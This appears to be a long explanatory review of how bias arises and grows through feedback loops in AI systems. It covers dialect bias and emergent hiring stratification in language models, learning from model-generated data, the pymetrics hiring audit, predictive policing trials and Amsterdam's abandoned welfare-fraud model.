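For models that write captions for images, *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) cites evidence that one established measure of bias gave inconsistent results depending on which software converted the sentences into numbers.

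More recent work confirms that the data do not fully determine what a generator produces. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) found that changing the procedure for those steps, or its settings, could increase or reduce bias without retraining. According to *Position* (2026), matching the share of women in each occupation in the training images to US labour statistics is not enough to make the generated images match those statistics, and no existing training method achieves this. It also says that there is a lack of studies that track bias quantitatively from the training data through every stage to the output.

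### Language models and side-by-side comparison

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) says that studies typically find stronger biases in language models' outputs than in their training data or the people who wrote it. It adds that language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people, a bias unlikely to come from the data. But companies seldom release the full training data of commercial models, so outside researchers often compare a model with people instead. A model that is more biased than a group of volunteers may still be no more biased than the text it learned from.

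Later training can also change what a model expresses more than it changes what the model has learned. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked inside three small open models for a pattern of activity that distinguishes self-described experts from novices. Strengthening the pattern raised the share of job applicants that one model recommended from 50% to 75%, and weakening it lowered the share to 25%. Users' demographic details could shift the pattern even when the difficulty of the model's answers did not change. This is weak evidence of hidden prejudice, however, because one model associated more expertise with black, Hispanic and low-income users, and Fuentes and Mueller report no significant differences by gender or race in their averaged results.

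The way someone uses a trained model can also widen a bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African-American Vernacular English, each paired with a version that paid workers had rewritten in Standard American English to express the same intent. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness, first rating each tweet separately and then both versions together.

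Kondapally and colleagues measured the disparity for each trait as

d = average difference between the paired ratings / standard deviation of those differences.

When the models rated tweets separately, they all rated the standard-dialect versions as more articulate, with effect sizes (d) between 0.59 and 0.69. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The disparities generally grew when the models rated the versions side by side, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. Stating each tweet's dialect widened them further for DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model.

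Comparing unlabelled tweets did not consistently widen the disparity in other versions of Meta's Llama. "Amplifies" here also refers to a difference between two ways of asking, rather than between a model and its training data. A worker who rewrites a tweet in another dialect may also tidy up its spelling or tone, which could account for part of the difference in ratings.

Even so, a developer who tests a model on one text at a time could underestimate its bias in hiring, where employers compare applicants with one another. Kondapally and colleagues tried training a model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores, and this worked less reliably when the model received the two together. However, they studied ratings of tweets, which did not affect any real hiring decisions.

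### When models learn from other models' output

Text and pictures made by models end up on the internet, where developers collect data for the next models. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* argues that this makes each new model more biased than the last. Whether this happens depends on how the models produce their output and on what else is in the training data.

Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto studied the first condition in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022). They found that bias stays more stable when a model's outputs behave like random samples from its training data, a property they call consistent calibration. In the cooking example, a model that labels 67% of unclear images "woman" passes on a data set with the same share. A model that always makes the single best guess labels all of them "woman", so later models train on data with no men among those cooks.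 Taori and Hashimoto ran tests in image classification, in recognising who does what in a picture, and in text generation. In all three, the models that behaved more like samplers were more stable, so sampling can be safer for later models even though it is less accurate than always making the best guess.

Small groups can still disappear by chance when a model samples its outputs. If 1% of the people in a data set belong to a minority, and a model that reproduces this proportion generates 100 examples of one person each, the chance that none shows a member of the minority is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A new model trained only on those examples could not learn to show one.

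In *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), Sierra Wyllie, Ilia Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot trained models over many generations, adding each generation's outputs to the training data of later ones. Accuracy, fairness between groups and the representation of minorities could all decline, even when the first data set was unbiased. Retraining can therefore create a disparity as well as enlarge one. But the researchers chose how much model output went into each training set, and companies that filter their data may use very different amounts.

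Fresh human data can limit the drift. Suppose that every model raises the share of women among cooks by 2 points above the share in its own training data. If each generation learns only from the last one's output, the share rises from 67% to 87% in ten generations and keeps going. Now let a fraction h of every training set be new human data, in which the share is always 67%. The model's output eventually settles at

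67% + 2%/h.

The figure settles at 71% with half human data and at 87% with one-tenth human data. The human data stop the exaggeration from growing without limit but do not remove it. The calculation assumes that each model adds the same amount of bias, although Zhao and colleagues found more amplification where data were more skewed.

Experiments on the quality of generated data had similar results. In 2023 Sina Alemohammad and colleagues found that image generators lost quality or diversity over generations unless each generation's training data included enough fresh real data. In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors kept growing when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed limited when developers kept the original human data and added the output to it. Neither result shows what happens to disparities between groups, since a model's average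 error can stay low while it performs badly for a small group. *Position* still treats it as an open question whether generated training data compound bias or merely make it harder to detect.

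## Experiments in which decisions feed back on models and people

When models learn from other models' output, their biases can still come from data that people produced. But a decision-maker can also become biased without unequal data, by acting on the results of a few early choices. Psychologists first demonstrated this with people, and researchers have since repeated the experiment with language models.

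### Four invented groups

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models play a hiring game designed for people. The player is a consultant in the fictional Toma City, whose residents come from four villages: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The city's 20 jobs fall into four classes, based on whether people associate them with competence and warmth. Doctors are high on both, lawyers on competence only, childcare aides on warmth only, and janitors on neither. In each of 40 rounds, one job falls vacant and one person from each village applies. The player hires one of the four applicants, learns at once whether the hire was a good fit, and earns a point if so.

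The player does not know that every applicant has a 90% chance of being a good fit for every job. Hiring at random would therefore earn as many points, on average, as any other strategy.

Wu and colleagues measure how strongly a player sorts the groups into different kinds of job with a stratification index. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a group's hires that fall in each of the four job classes, the spread of that group's jobs is its entropy,

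H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄).

H is 2 if a group's hires are spread evenly across the classes and 0 if they are all in one class. The index is 2 minus the average H of the four groups. Suppose Tufas get all ten jobs like doctor and Aimas get all ten jobs like lawyer, while Rekus and Wekis each get half of the jobs in each of the other two classes. The values of H are then 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5, so the index is 1.5.

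For each score, the last column of the table gives the share of every group's hires that would have to be in a single class, with the rest spread evenly, to produce it.

| Player | Stratification index | Equivalent share in one class |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 53% |
| People | 0.84 | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 | 78% |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 | 90% |
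| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 | 97% |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

Random assignment scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, and a random split of so few is rarely even. The figure for people comes from 200 participants recruited online for an earlier study. The leading models also included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. All seven date from 2024 or 2025, so later models may behave differently.

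Newer and larger models stratified more in every family that Wu and colleagues compared. When answering directly, Claude 3 Haiku was close to random assignment, while Claude Sonnet 4's stratification score was more than eight times as high. Models that did better on BBQ, the benchmark of questions about stereotypes, also tended to stratify more in the game. Each BBQ question stands alone, so the benchmark cannot detect a bias that takes several rounds to form.

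The index does not capture the unfairness of hiring from only one group. A player who hired a Tufa for every vacancy would score zero, because Tufas would be spread evenly over all the classes.

### Did the models start out neutral?

If a model already associated the name "Tufa" with doctors, the game would only reveal an existing bias. Wu and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They found that the pattern changed from game to game about as much as it did with people, so a group that got the best jobs in one game might get the worst in the next. They also asked five models to fill a single vacancy, 20 times for each of the 20 jobs, with no earlier results to go on.

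The index for these first choices ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. Wu and colleagues treat this as neutral because it is below the 0.25 for random assignment, but that benchmark comes from games of 40 hires. With 400 hires, random assignment would score only about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 0.23 when answering directly, therefore seems to have had some preference from the start, perhaps because of the names or their order in the question. The evidence for a new bias is stronger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.04 on first choices but stratified more than people did over a full game.

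### A lucky first hire

*Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2021) explains how a neutral player can end up with a stereotype. Every choice can earn a point and also gives information about one group. The player has to balance exploration (trying a group to learn about it) against repeating what has already worked.

They simulated a simpler game without different kinds of job. The simulated player starts with no preference and estimates a group's success rate from its record so far:

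estimate = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2).

In each round, the player draws a random value for each group from the range that is plausible given that group's record, then picks the group with the highest value. Statisticians call this method Thompson sampling. The table shows what happens after the player has tried only Tufas.

| Results with Tufas so far | Estimated success rate | Chance of picking a Tufa next |
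|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% |
| One success | 67% | 40% |
| Two successes | 75% | 50% |
| Five successes | 86% | 67% |
| One failure | 33% | 10% |

After two successes with Tufas, the player is as likely to pick a Tufa as to pick from the other three groups combined. It still estimates a 50% success rate for those groups, although their true rate is 90%, and the estimate cannot improve until it tries them. This is another case of selective labels. The player cannot detect the mistake from its points either, because Tufas are as good a choice as anyone else.

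The urn model of police patrols also turns early luck into a lasting difference, but the officer there only follows past records, while the player in this game uses a sensible method to find the best group. When Bai, Fiske and Griffiths gave the groups success rates ranging from 10% to 90%, the same method found the best group and estimated most of the rates accurately. When every group had a 90% success rate, the method favoured one group and underestimated the rest, and picking at random gave more accurate estimates. People in two online experiments (2,404 in total) formed the same false impressions.

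This may explain why more capable models stratified more. Wu and colleagues suggest that such models give more weight to past outcomes, so after one Tufa doctor succeeds, they tend to choose another. An older model that is less influenced by the results has less opportunity to form a stereotype.

In another test, Wu and colleagues gave each group a real advantage in one class of job, with a success rate of 90% there and 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named the best group for a job 26% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Playing 80 rounds did not help. They attribute this to poor exploration, but 40 rounds allow only two or three hires for each combination of group and job class. Even a player who explored perfectly could not reliably distinguish 90% from 85% with so few hires.

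### What reduced the sorting

Wu and colleagues then changed the model's settings, the task and the instructions.

| Change | Effect on stratification |
|---|---|
| Higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random | No significant fall in three of four models, and a fall to 0.91 in Qwen 2.5 72B |
| Reasoning step by step before answering | A fall in most models, but often not a significant one |
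| Settling refugees or assigning conscripts, with no points to earn | Still high, with averages of 1.13 and 1.26 |
| A success rate of 10% for everyone | Lower, but by very different amounts in different models |
| Adding each refugee's age and education | An average fall of 0.70 |
| Adding each refugee's hair colour and tattoo | An average fall of 0.42 |
| Asking for fairness, or describing the city as one that values diversity | Sometimes lower, but much less than with a bonus |
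| Paying a bonus for variety | Below random assignment in almost every case, though Gemini 2.5 Flash remained biased |

A low success rate helps because a player whose hires keep failing has a reason to try someone else. Reasoning can make a large difference in some conditions. With a 10% success rate, Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 when it answered directly but 0.31 when it reasoned first.

The bonus made exploration pay. For each hire, the player received an extra

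1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from the same group in that class of job).

Suppose a player has hired four Tufas for jobs like doctor and expects the next one to succeed 90% of the time. Hiring another Tufa is worth 0.9 + 1/5 = 1.1 points on average. The player has never hired a Weki for such a job and gives one a 50% chance of success, so hiring a Weki is worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 points on average. The player therefore picks the Weki and learns about a neglected group.

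This was the most effective change, but the bonus directly rewards the even spread that the index measures. The result shows that models respond more to a clearly stated reward than to a general request for fairness, but not that they would explore well if rewarded only for learning which applicants succeed. Wu and colleagues also found that the bonus could reduce the number of successful hires when groups really do suit different jobs, and an employer may not know in advance whether they do.

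### When managers share their results

An applicant overlooked by one manager can try another, but this helps only if the managers favour different groups. In *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, Gao and Bai (2025) simulated markets in which ten managers hired from ten equally productive groups. In some markets, the managers learned only from their own hires, while in others they saw everyone's choices and outcomes.

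| Managers | Learning alone | Sharing results |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated players using Thompson sampling, 1,000 rounds | About 10% of hires for each group | More than half of hires in a few groups, and under 1% for some others |
| GPT-4o, 200 rounds | 5% to 15% for each group | About 80% for one group |
| People, 50 rounds | Hires spread more evenly | One group had over half of the final hires in more than 78% of trials |

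In the experiment with people, Gao and Bai randomly assigned 2,000 participants to different conditions. Sharing reduced the entropy of the participants' hiring by 48.5% but did not improve the success of their hires.

Managers who learned alone could each have been biased even though the results across the market were even, because if the ten managers favoured different groups, their preferences would largely cancel out. When managers share results, one group's lucky start influences all ten. A company that uses a single model with a shared memory in every branch might create the same problem, though Gao and Bai did not test a real company.

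But when one group really was more productive, people who shared results earned 17% more than those who learned alone, an advantage an employer would lose by stopping managers from sharing. Gao and Bai found that starting with high expectations of every group reduced the concentration without removing it. Managers then have a reason to try a group that nobody has tried, because it looks at least as promising as one with a good record.

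### How far the game resembles hiring

The games show that unequal treatment can arise without prejudice in the data or any real difference between groups, but not how much of the inequality in actual hiring arises this way. In the basic version, the player is told only each applicant's village, whereas employers see qualifications and experience. Sorting fell when the models received relevant facts about each person, so the basic game probably exaggerates the effect.

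The player also learns immediately whether each hire succeeded. An employer may wait months to find out, and managers may disagree. Slow feedback could weaken the loop by making each result less clear, or it could leave a first impression uncorrected for longer. None of these experiments tested which effect is stronger. Forty rounds are also too few to show whether a player would eventually return to the neglected groups.

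When Wu and colleagues replaced the villages with white, black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and the jobs with ones stereotypically associated with those groups, two models still stratified the applicants heavily by group. But the pattern was much the same in every game, which suggests that the models were mostly applying existing stereotypes. In practice, it would be difficult to separate a newly formed bias from an inherited one. Evidence about real applicants has to come from studies of systems in use, such as an audit of 3.4 million job applicants.

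The game does not fit either reading of bias neatly. Toma City has no history of discrimination, so past inequality cannot explain the sorting there. There is also no mislabelled data to repair, and a model that keeps hiring Tufas as doctors is already maximising its expected score. Rewriting the goal removed most of the sorting, as someone who sees bias as a technical defect would hope, but somebody first had to decide that the distribution of jobs matters as well as the number of good hires.

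### A slight tendency, passed to a model and back

People can also learn a bias from a model. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) began by studying bias in the statistical sense. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

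The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers, and it labelled 65% of new sets "more sad". The same kind of model was 96% accurate when trained on the correct answers, so it could do the task. The exaggeration came from inconsistent labels, which led the model to favour the more common answer. Similarly, when a cook's face is not visible, a model does best by always guessing the more common sex. When Glickman and Sharot trained the model on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time.

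Another 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces. After each answer, they saw the model's answer and could change their own. Before working with the model, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they chose "more sad" in 56.3% of their first answers, a large effect (d = 0.84), and the figure was 61.4% in the last of six blocks. They gave these first answers before seeing the model's answer to the same set, so they were not merely copying it.

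To find out why, Glickman and Sharot varied both the source of the answers and what they told participants about it, with 50 people in each condition.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A model | 61.4% |
| Model | Another person | 55.3% |
| People | A model | 54.6% |
| People | Another person | No significant rise over time |

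The model had more influence both because its answers were more one-sided and because participants believed the answers came from a model. Participants had little reason to distrust it, because the researchers had told them it was trained for the task. Learning from a source that seems more skilled can be reasonable even when the source is wrong.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated the percentage of moving dots travelling to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised participants' average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points, so they took on only a small part of its error. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but Glickman and Sharot measured equal influence from both.

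A third experiment, with 100 people, concerned a social stereotype. Participants repeatedly looked at six faces, of a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. Some then saw images of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. These participants chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead chose white men 28.4% of the time before and 27.3% afterwards. The difference between the groups was moderate (d = 0.46).

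This is closer to the bias that matters for jobs, but the participants were choosing a likely manager from photographs, not hiring one. They answered soon after seeing the images, so Glickman and Sharot do not know how long the change lasts. Glickman and Sharot also did not train a new model on the altered choices, so the experiment covers only the step from the model to people.

### People who review a model's recommendations

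Many employers have a person check an AI system's recommendation before rejecting an applicant. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this arrangement with 528 people, who screened résumés for 16 high- and low-status occupations across 1,526 scenarios. The researchers controlled the quality of the résumés and indicated race through names and membership of affinity groups. They simulated the AI system's recommendations, which let them set how strongly the system favoured one race.

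According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people who had no AI system, or a neutral one, chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the system moderately favoured either group, people favoured that group too. When the bias was severe, they picked the system's favoured candidates about 90% of the time. The equal rates without a biased system show that participants' own preferences did not produce the gap seen with one.

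Because the researchers had controlled for candidate quality, a reviewer would often have had little reason to reject any particular recommendation. The bias was in the pattern across many recommendations, which is harder to notice when choosing one candidate at a time. Reviewers might overrule the system more often if it recommended obviously unqualified candidates, so the 90% figure does not show how often people follow such recommendations in general.

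Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory system or one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow the advice of either system, and their oversight did not prevent the first from discriminating.

However, the professionals largely ignored the advice, according to a summary from the EU Policy Lab (2024), a research group at the European Commission, whereas participants in the résumé experiment mostly followed it. Differences in experience or in the tasks might explain this, but neither experiment isolated the reason. Reviewers who ignore a system rely more on their own judgement, which may also be unfair. According to the European Commission's record of the study, decisions made with the fair system showed less gender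 bias, but participants' own biases still affected their decisions. In interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

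## Audits and field trials of systems in use

No applicant gained or lost a job in those experiments. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied real applicants in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens applicants for large employers. The records cover 3.4 million people who made 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

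### Screening by computer game

Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each position at each employer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 people who already do the job from random people in its database, based only on how they played. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and those who score above 0.5 are recommended. On average, 41.8% of applications got no recommendation.

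Bommasani and colleagues treat a missing recommendation as a rejection, because recruiters with an average of 2,404 applications per position are unlikely to read those that were not recommended. But they could not see the employers' final decisions, and some employers divided the scores into more than two levels.

They then applied the four-fifths rule to each position and counted adverse impact only where the gap was also statistically significant. The third column of the table is calculated from the second.

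| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to the white rate | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.62% | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.32% | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.80% | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.46% | 0.82% |

Every pooled ratio is well above 0.8, so an auditor who combined all the positions would find no adverse impact. Pooling can hide adverse impact in a single position. Suppose 1,000 black and 1,000 white people apply for each of two jobs. For the first job, the model recommends 580 black and 600 white applicants, a ratio of 0.97. For the second, it recommends 420 and 560, a ratio of 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold. Across both jobs, it recommends 1,000 black and 1,160 white applicants, a ratio of 0.86, which is above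 the threshold.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains the effect with the example of a tool that often recommends black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Such cancellation could explain some of the difference, but dilution by positions with small gaps probably matters more, because only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants, compared with 82 for black applicants.

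If the models had recommended black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have passed. Disparities between men and women were small overall, but they were larger between groups defined by both race and sex. About 44% of black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on black women, and 35% of black men's went to positions with adverse impact on black men. Part of that increase comes from dividing applicants into more groups, because the highest recommendation rate among many small groups tends to be higher than the highest among a few large ones.

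These figures may be too low. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 had done so. They also applied a statistical correction because, with hundreds of positions tested, some would fail by chance. Without that correction, the share of positions with adverse impact on black applicants would be 17.6%.

### Why earlier audits found little

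Researchers at pymetrics had published an analysis that pooled applications across positions and employers and found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under US law. Bommasani and colleagues got a similar result when they pooled applications in the same way, but they argue that pooling misreads the federal guidelines, which apply to each job and were written to identify discrimination by a single employer.

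Outside researchers led by Christo Wilson had also examined seven pymetrics models, in a study the company funded. They confirmed that the training process constrained those models to avoid adverse impact. Both findings could be correct, because a model can satisfy the four-fifths rule on the people a developer uses to test it and fail it on the people who later apply, particularly if a job attracts an unusual mix of applicants.

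Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The closest thing to a company position is an earlier document for job applicants, pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, which describes an annual bias audit by an outside firm, BABL AI, under a New York City law. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance appears to call for merging data from different positions and employers. A vendor could therefore follow the guidance and still miss the disparities in the table.

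The audit does not show what caused the disparities. Interviewed by Smith (2026) in *Q&A*, Sarah Bana guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. In the balloon-popping game, for example, a person close to poverty may have good reason to be cautious. The models also learn from each employer's current staff, who may not be diverse. If so, removing names and résumés would not remove the influence of earlier hiring.

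Bommasani and colleagues also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so the records cannot show whether an employer could justify a disparity by validating the games.

### Rejected everywhere

Two employers that use pymetrics may not evaluate an applicant independently. Pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so one poor session can affect most of a year's applications. Different companies also shared 42 of the models, and an applicant to two companies that share a model gets the same score from both.

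Some people will be rejected everywhere even if employers decide independently. Suppose an applicant tries k positions, which recommend shares s₁, s₂, … sₖ of their applicants. If the decisions are unrelated, the chance of getting no recommendation is

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ).

If four positions each independently turned away 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people who applied to all four would get no recommendation. Among people who applied to exactly four positions, the observed share was 10%. For ten positions, the same calculation gives about one person in 6,000, but the observed share was 4%. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate for their baseline rather than one average. Universal rejection was more common than this baseline predicted at every number of applications they examined.

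The number of people involved falls quickly as the number of applications per person rises. Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, about 3,600 were rejected by all four. Only 522 people applied to ten, so the 4% represents about 20 people. The 84% of applicants who applied to just one position provide no evidence about repeated rejection.

The excess could have causes other than a shared vendor. The baseline treats applicants as interchangeable, but a poorly qualified applicant would be rejected more often than average even by ten unconnected employers who each judged carefully. Bommasani and colleagues tried to address this using an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. The rate of universal rejection in that experiment closely matched the baseline.

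That comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that could make independent employers agree. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of information about applicants' quality affects this finding, though not the finding of adverse impact. The shared models and reused game results show that some applicants get fewer independent chances than they think, but not how much of the excess comes from this.

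They also asked whether applying more widely would help. Pymetrics ran 495 models on a random sample of applicants and obtained usable results for 939. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models. But people cannot apply for every job in every city. When the simulated applicants applied only for positions linked to their own by shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of universal rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

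### A randomised trial in Los Angeles

An audit of past records cannot show what would have happened without the software. A randomised trial of predictive policing ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses this trial to compare arrests by race.

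Each day, a crime analyst in each division marked 20 squares on a map, each 500 feet across, where burglary, car theft or theft from a car seemed most likely. The analysts spent one and a half to two hours a day on this, according to CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates crime programmes. An algorithm, later sold as PredPol, independently chose 20 squares. A random number generator determined which map officers received. The maps looked alike, so officers did not know whether the analyst or the algorithm had chosen the squares, which they visited when they had time. The trial produced 510 usable days, 249 with the algorithm's maps and 261 with the analysts'.

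The shares in the table are calculated from the arrest counts that Brantingham and colleagues published for the three groups they studied.

| Division | Map | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | Analyst | 11.5% | 68.9% | 19.6% |
| Foothill | Algorithm | 10.8% | 69.2% | 20.0% |
| North Hollywood | Analyst | 14.9% | 57.4% | 27.6% |
| North Hollywood | Algorithm | 14.9% | 57.5% | 27.6% |
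| Southwest | Analyst | 66.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% |
| Southwest | Algorithm | 67.3% | 30.0% | 2.7% |

The mix was nearly the same on both kinds of day. The p-value was 0.70, which means that if the choice of map had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 70% of the time. The total number of arrests did not change significantly either.

Inside the squares, however, officers made nearly twice as many arrests in those chosen by the algorithm (326) as in those chosen by analysts (169), after an adjustment for the smaller number of algorithm days in North Hollywood. The algorithm's squares also had more than twice as much reported crime. In Foothill, arrests per reported crime were lower in the algorithm's squares (8.5%) than in the analysts' (14.9%), while the other two divisions showed no significant difference. Brantingham and colleagues conclude that officers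 made more arrests in the algorithm's squares because it was better at finding places with crime.

Arrests in the squares made up 3% of all arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days, so they could hardly change the racial mix of all arrests. Even if every additional arrest in the squares had been of a black person, the black share of all arrests would have risen by about two percentage points. Within the squares, black people made up 49% of arrests on analyst days and 56% on algorithm days. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.40), but with so few arrests, a real shift of several points could easily have gone undetected.

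Some of the researchers had a financial interest in the result. Brantingham and colleagues disclosed that Jeffrey Brantingham and George Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol. In the original report on the trial's effect on crime, by Mohler, Bertozzi, Brantingham and others (2015), five of the authors declared that they held stock in the company. Choosing between the maps at random after both had been drawn limits how far anyone could have skewed the result, but the researchers could still choose which outcomes to study.

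### Does the trial contradict the simulations?

The patrol simulations suggested that officers could keep returning to one area because they had recorded crime there before. The trial does not refute this.

One limit of the Los Angeles findings is the type of crime. The algorithm used burglaries and thefts, which victims usually report, so even the urn model would predict only a small error. Brantingham and colleagues accept this limit and write that "pessimism may be warranted" if police feed the algorithm arrests or offences that depend on officers' discretion.

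The trial is also limited because it compared the algorithm's maps with maps made by analysts. Both directed officers to places with past crime, and the analysts could use any information they liked. If the analysts' maps were already skewed towards one group's neighbourhoods, an equally skewed algorithm would show no difference. The trial is therefore evidence that a police force already using hot-spot maps probably won't change the racial mix of arrests much by switching to this algorithm, but it doesn't show whether targeted patrols of either kind are fair.

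The design also makes a feedback loop hard to detect. Every morning the software recalculated its settings from the previous 365 days of crime, including crimes that officers had recorded while following the analysts' maps. The analysts studied recent crime as well, including crimes recorded on algorithm days, so any loop would have affected both kinds of map. The trial lasted eight months at most in any division, too short to follow a disparity over years of retraining.

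Finally, Brantingham and colleagues did not count stops or searches that ended without an arrest, and they say that their analysis gives no guidance on whether the arrests themselves were biased.

### What happened inside the squares in another city

A later study, Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), compares squares that police were told to patrol with similar squares that they were not. It covers an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes that the software used to choose squares. Officers began to receive a new set of squares, but the software kept calculating the old set in the background. Jabri could therefore compare the squares that officers saw before the change with those they would have seen afterwards under the old list of crimes, while controlling for each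 square's recent crime.

Sending officers to a square reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per thousand squares per shift, from an average of 9.3. Jabri found no sign that the crime had moved to neighbouring squares.

The effect on arrests was less even. Jabri compared the change in each group's arrests with the number that would have happened anyway, because one extra arrest is a larger proportional increase where arrests are rare. For serious violent crime, arrests of white people fell in the targeted squares and the squares around them, while arrests of black people did not, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. There was weaker evidence that arrests of black people rose in traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion. Jabri found no such disparity for serious property crime.

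This is consistent with the Los Angeles result, because the two studies compare different things. Switching from an analyst's map to an algorithm's may not change the racial mix of arrests, even if being on either map affects black and white residents differently. However, Jabri's design is weaker than a randomised trial, because it depends on the 2019 change being unrelated to other changes in crime or policing, and because Jabri could not directly observe where officers went.

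### Amsterdam tries to build a fair system

The city of Amsterdam set out to build a fair system from the start, whereas police departments bought PredPol ready-made. Amsterdam's welfare department developed Smart Check, a model to flag applications for social assistance that deserved closer investigation. According to its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, the model used 15 data points and was trained on past applications. A staff member then checked the flagged applications. The city also tested the model for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality.

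The model learned which applications were associated with further investigation. This created a selective labels problem, because its records would not show fraud by people whom nobody had investigated.

Amsterdam followed much of the usual advice. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentator's account, says that officials consulted the people affected and chose a type of model whose reasoning they could inspect. When an early version wrongly flagged too many migrants and men, they reweighted the training data.

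Reweighting changes how much each past record counts. Suppose staff had marked 300 of 500 migrants' applications for investigation, but 200 of 500 others. A developer could count each marked migrant record as 0.83 of a record and each unmarked one as 1.25, and swap the two weights for everyone else. In the weighted data, half of each group would be marked, so the model would be less likely to treat migration as a warning sign.

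The city then tried the revised model on real applications. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the reporting, some biases remained in this pilot, including one against women. MIT Technology Review (2025), which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, reported that officials found the system neither fair nor effective, and the city abandoned it.

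A correction like this is based on the records a developer already has, so it does not guarantee the same result for new applicants, whose circumstances may differ. Balancing the records by one characteristic can also change how the model treats another. Someone who favours the social-conditions reading might ask why the city needed to rank poor people by suspicion at all. On the technical-defect reading, one could conclude that the pilot was useful because it caught a fault that testing on old data had missed. The pilot only partly supports that argument, since officials looked for bias, found it and tried to repair it, but still did not get a system they were willing to use.

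### Compared with what people do

A biased algorithm can still be an improvement if it replaces a more biased procedure. A 2018 bail simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues suggested this, but in Kentucky, the racial gap in bail decisions widened after judges began using an algorithm's risk scores while still making the final decisions themselves.

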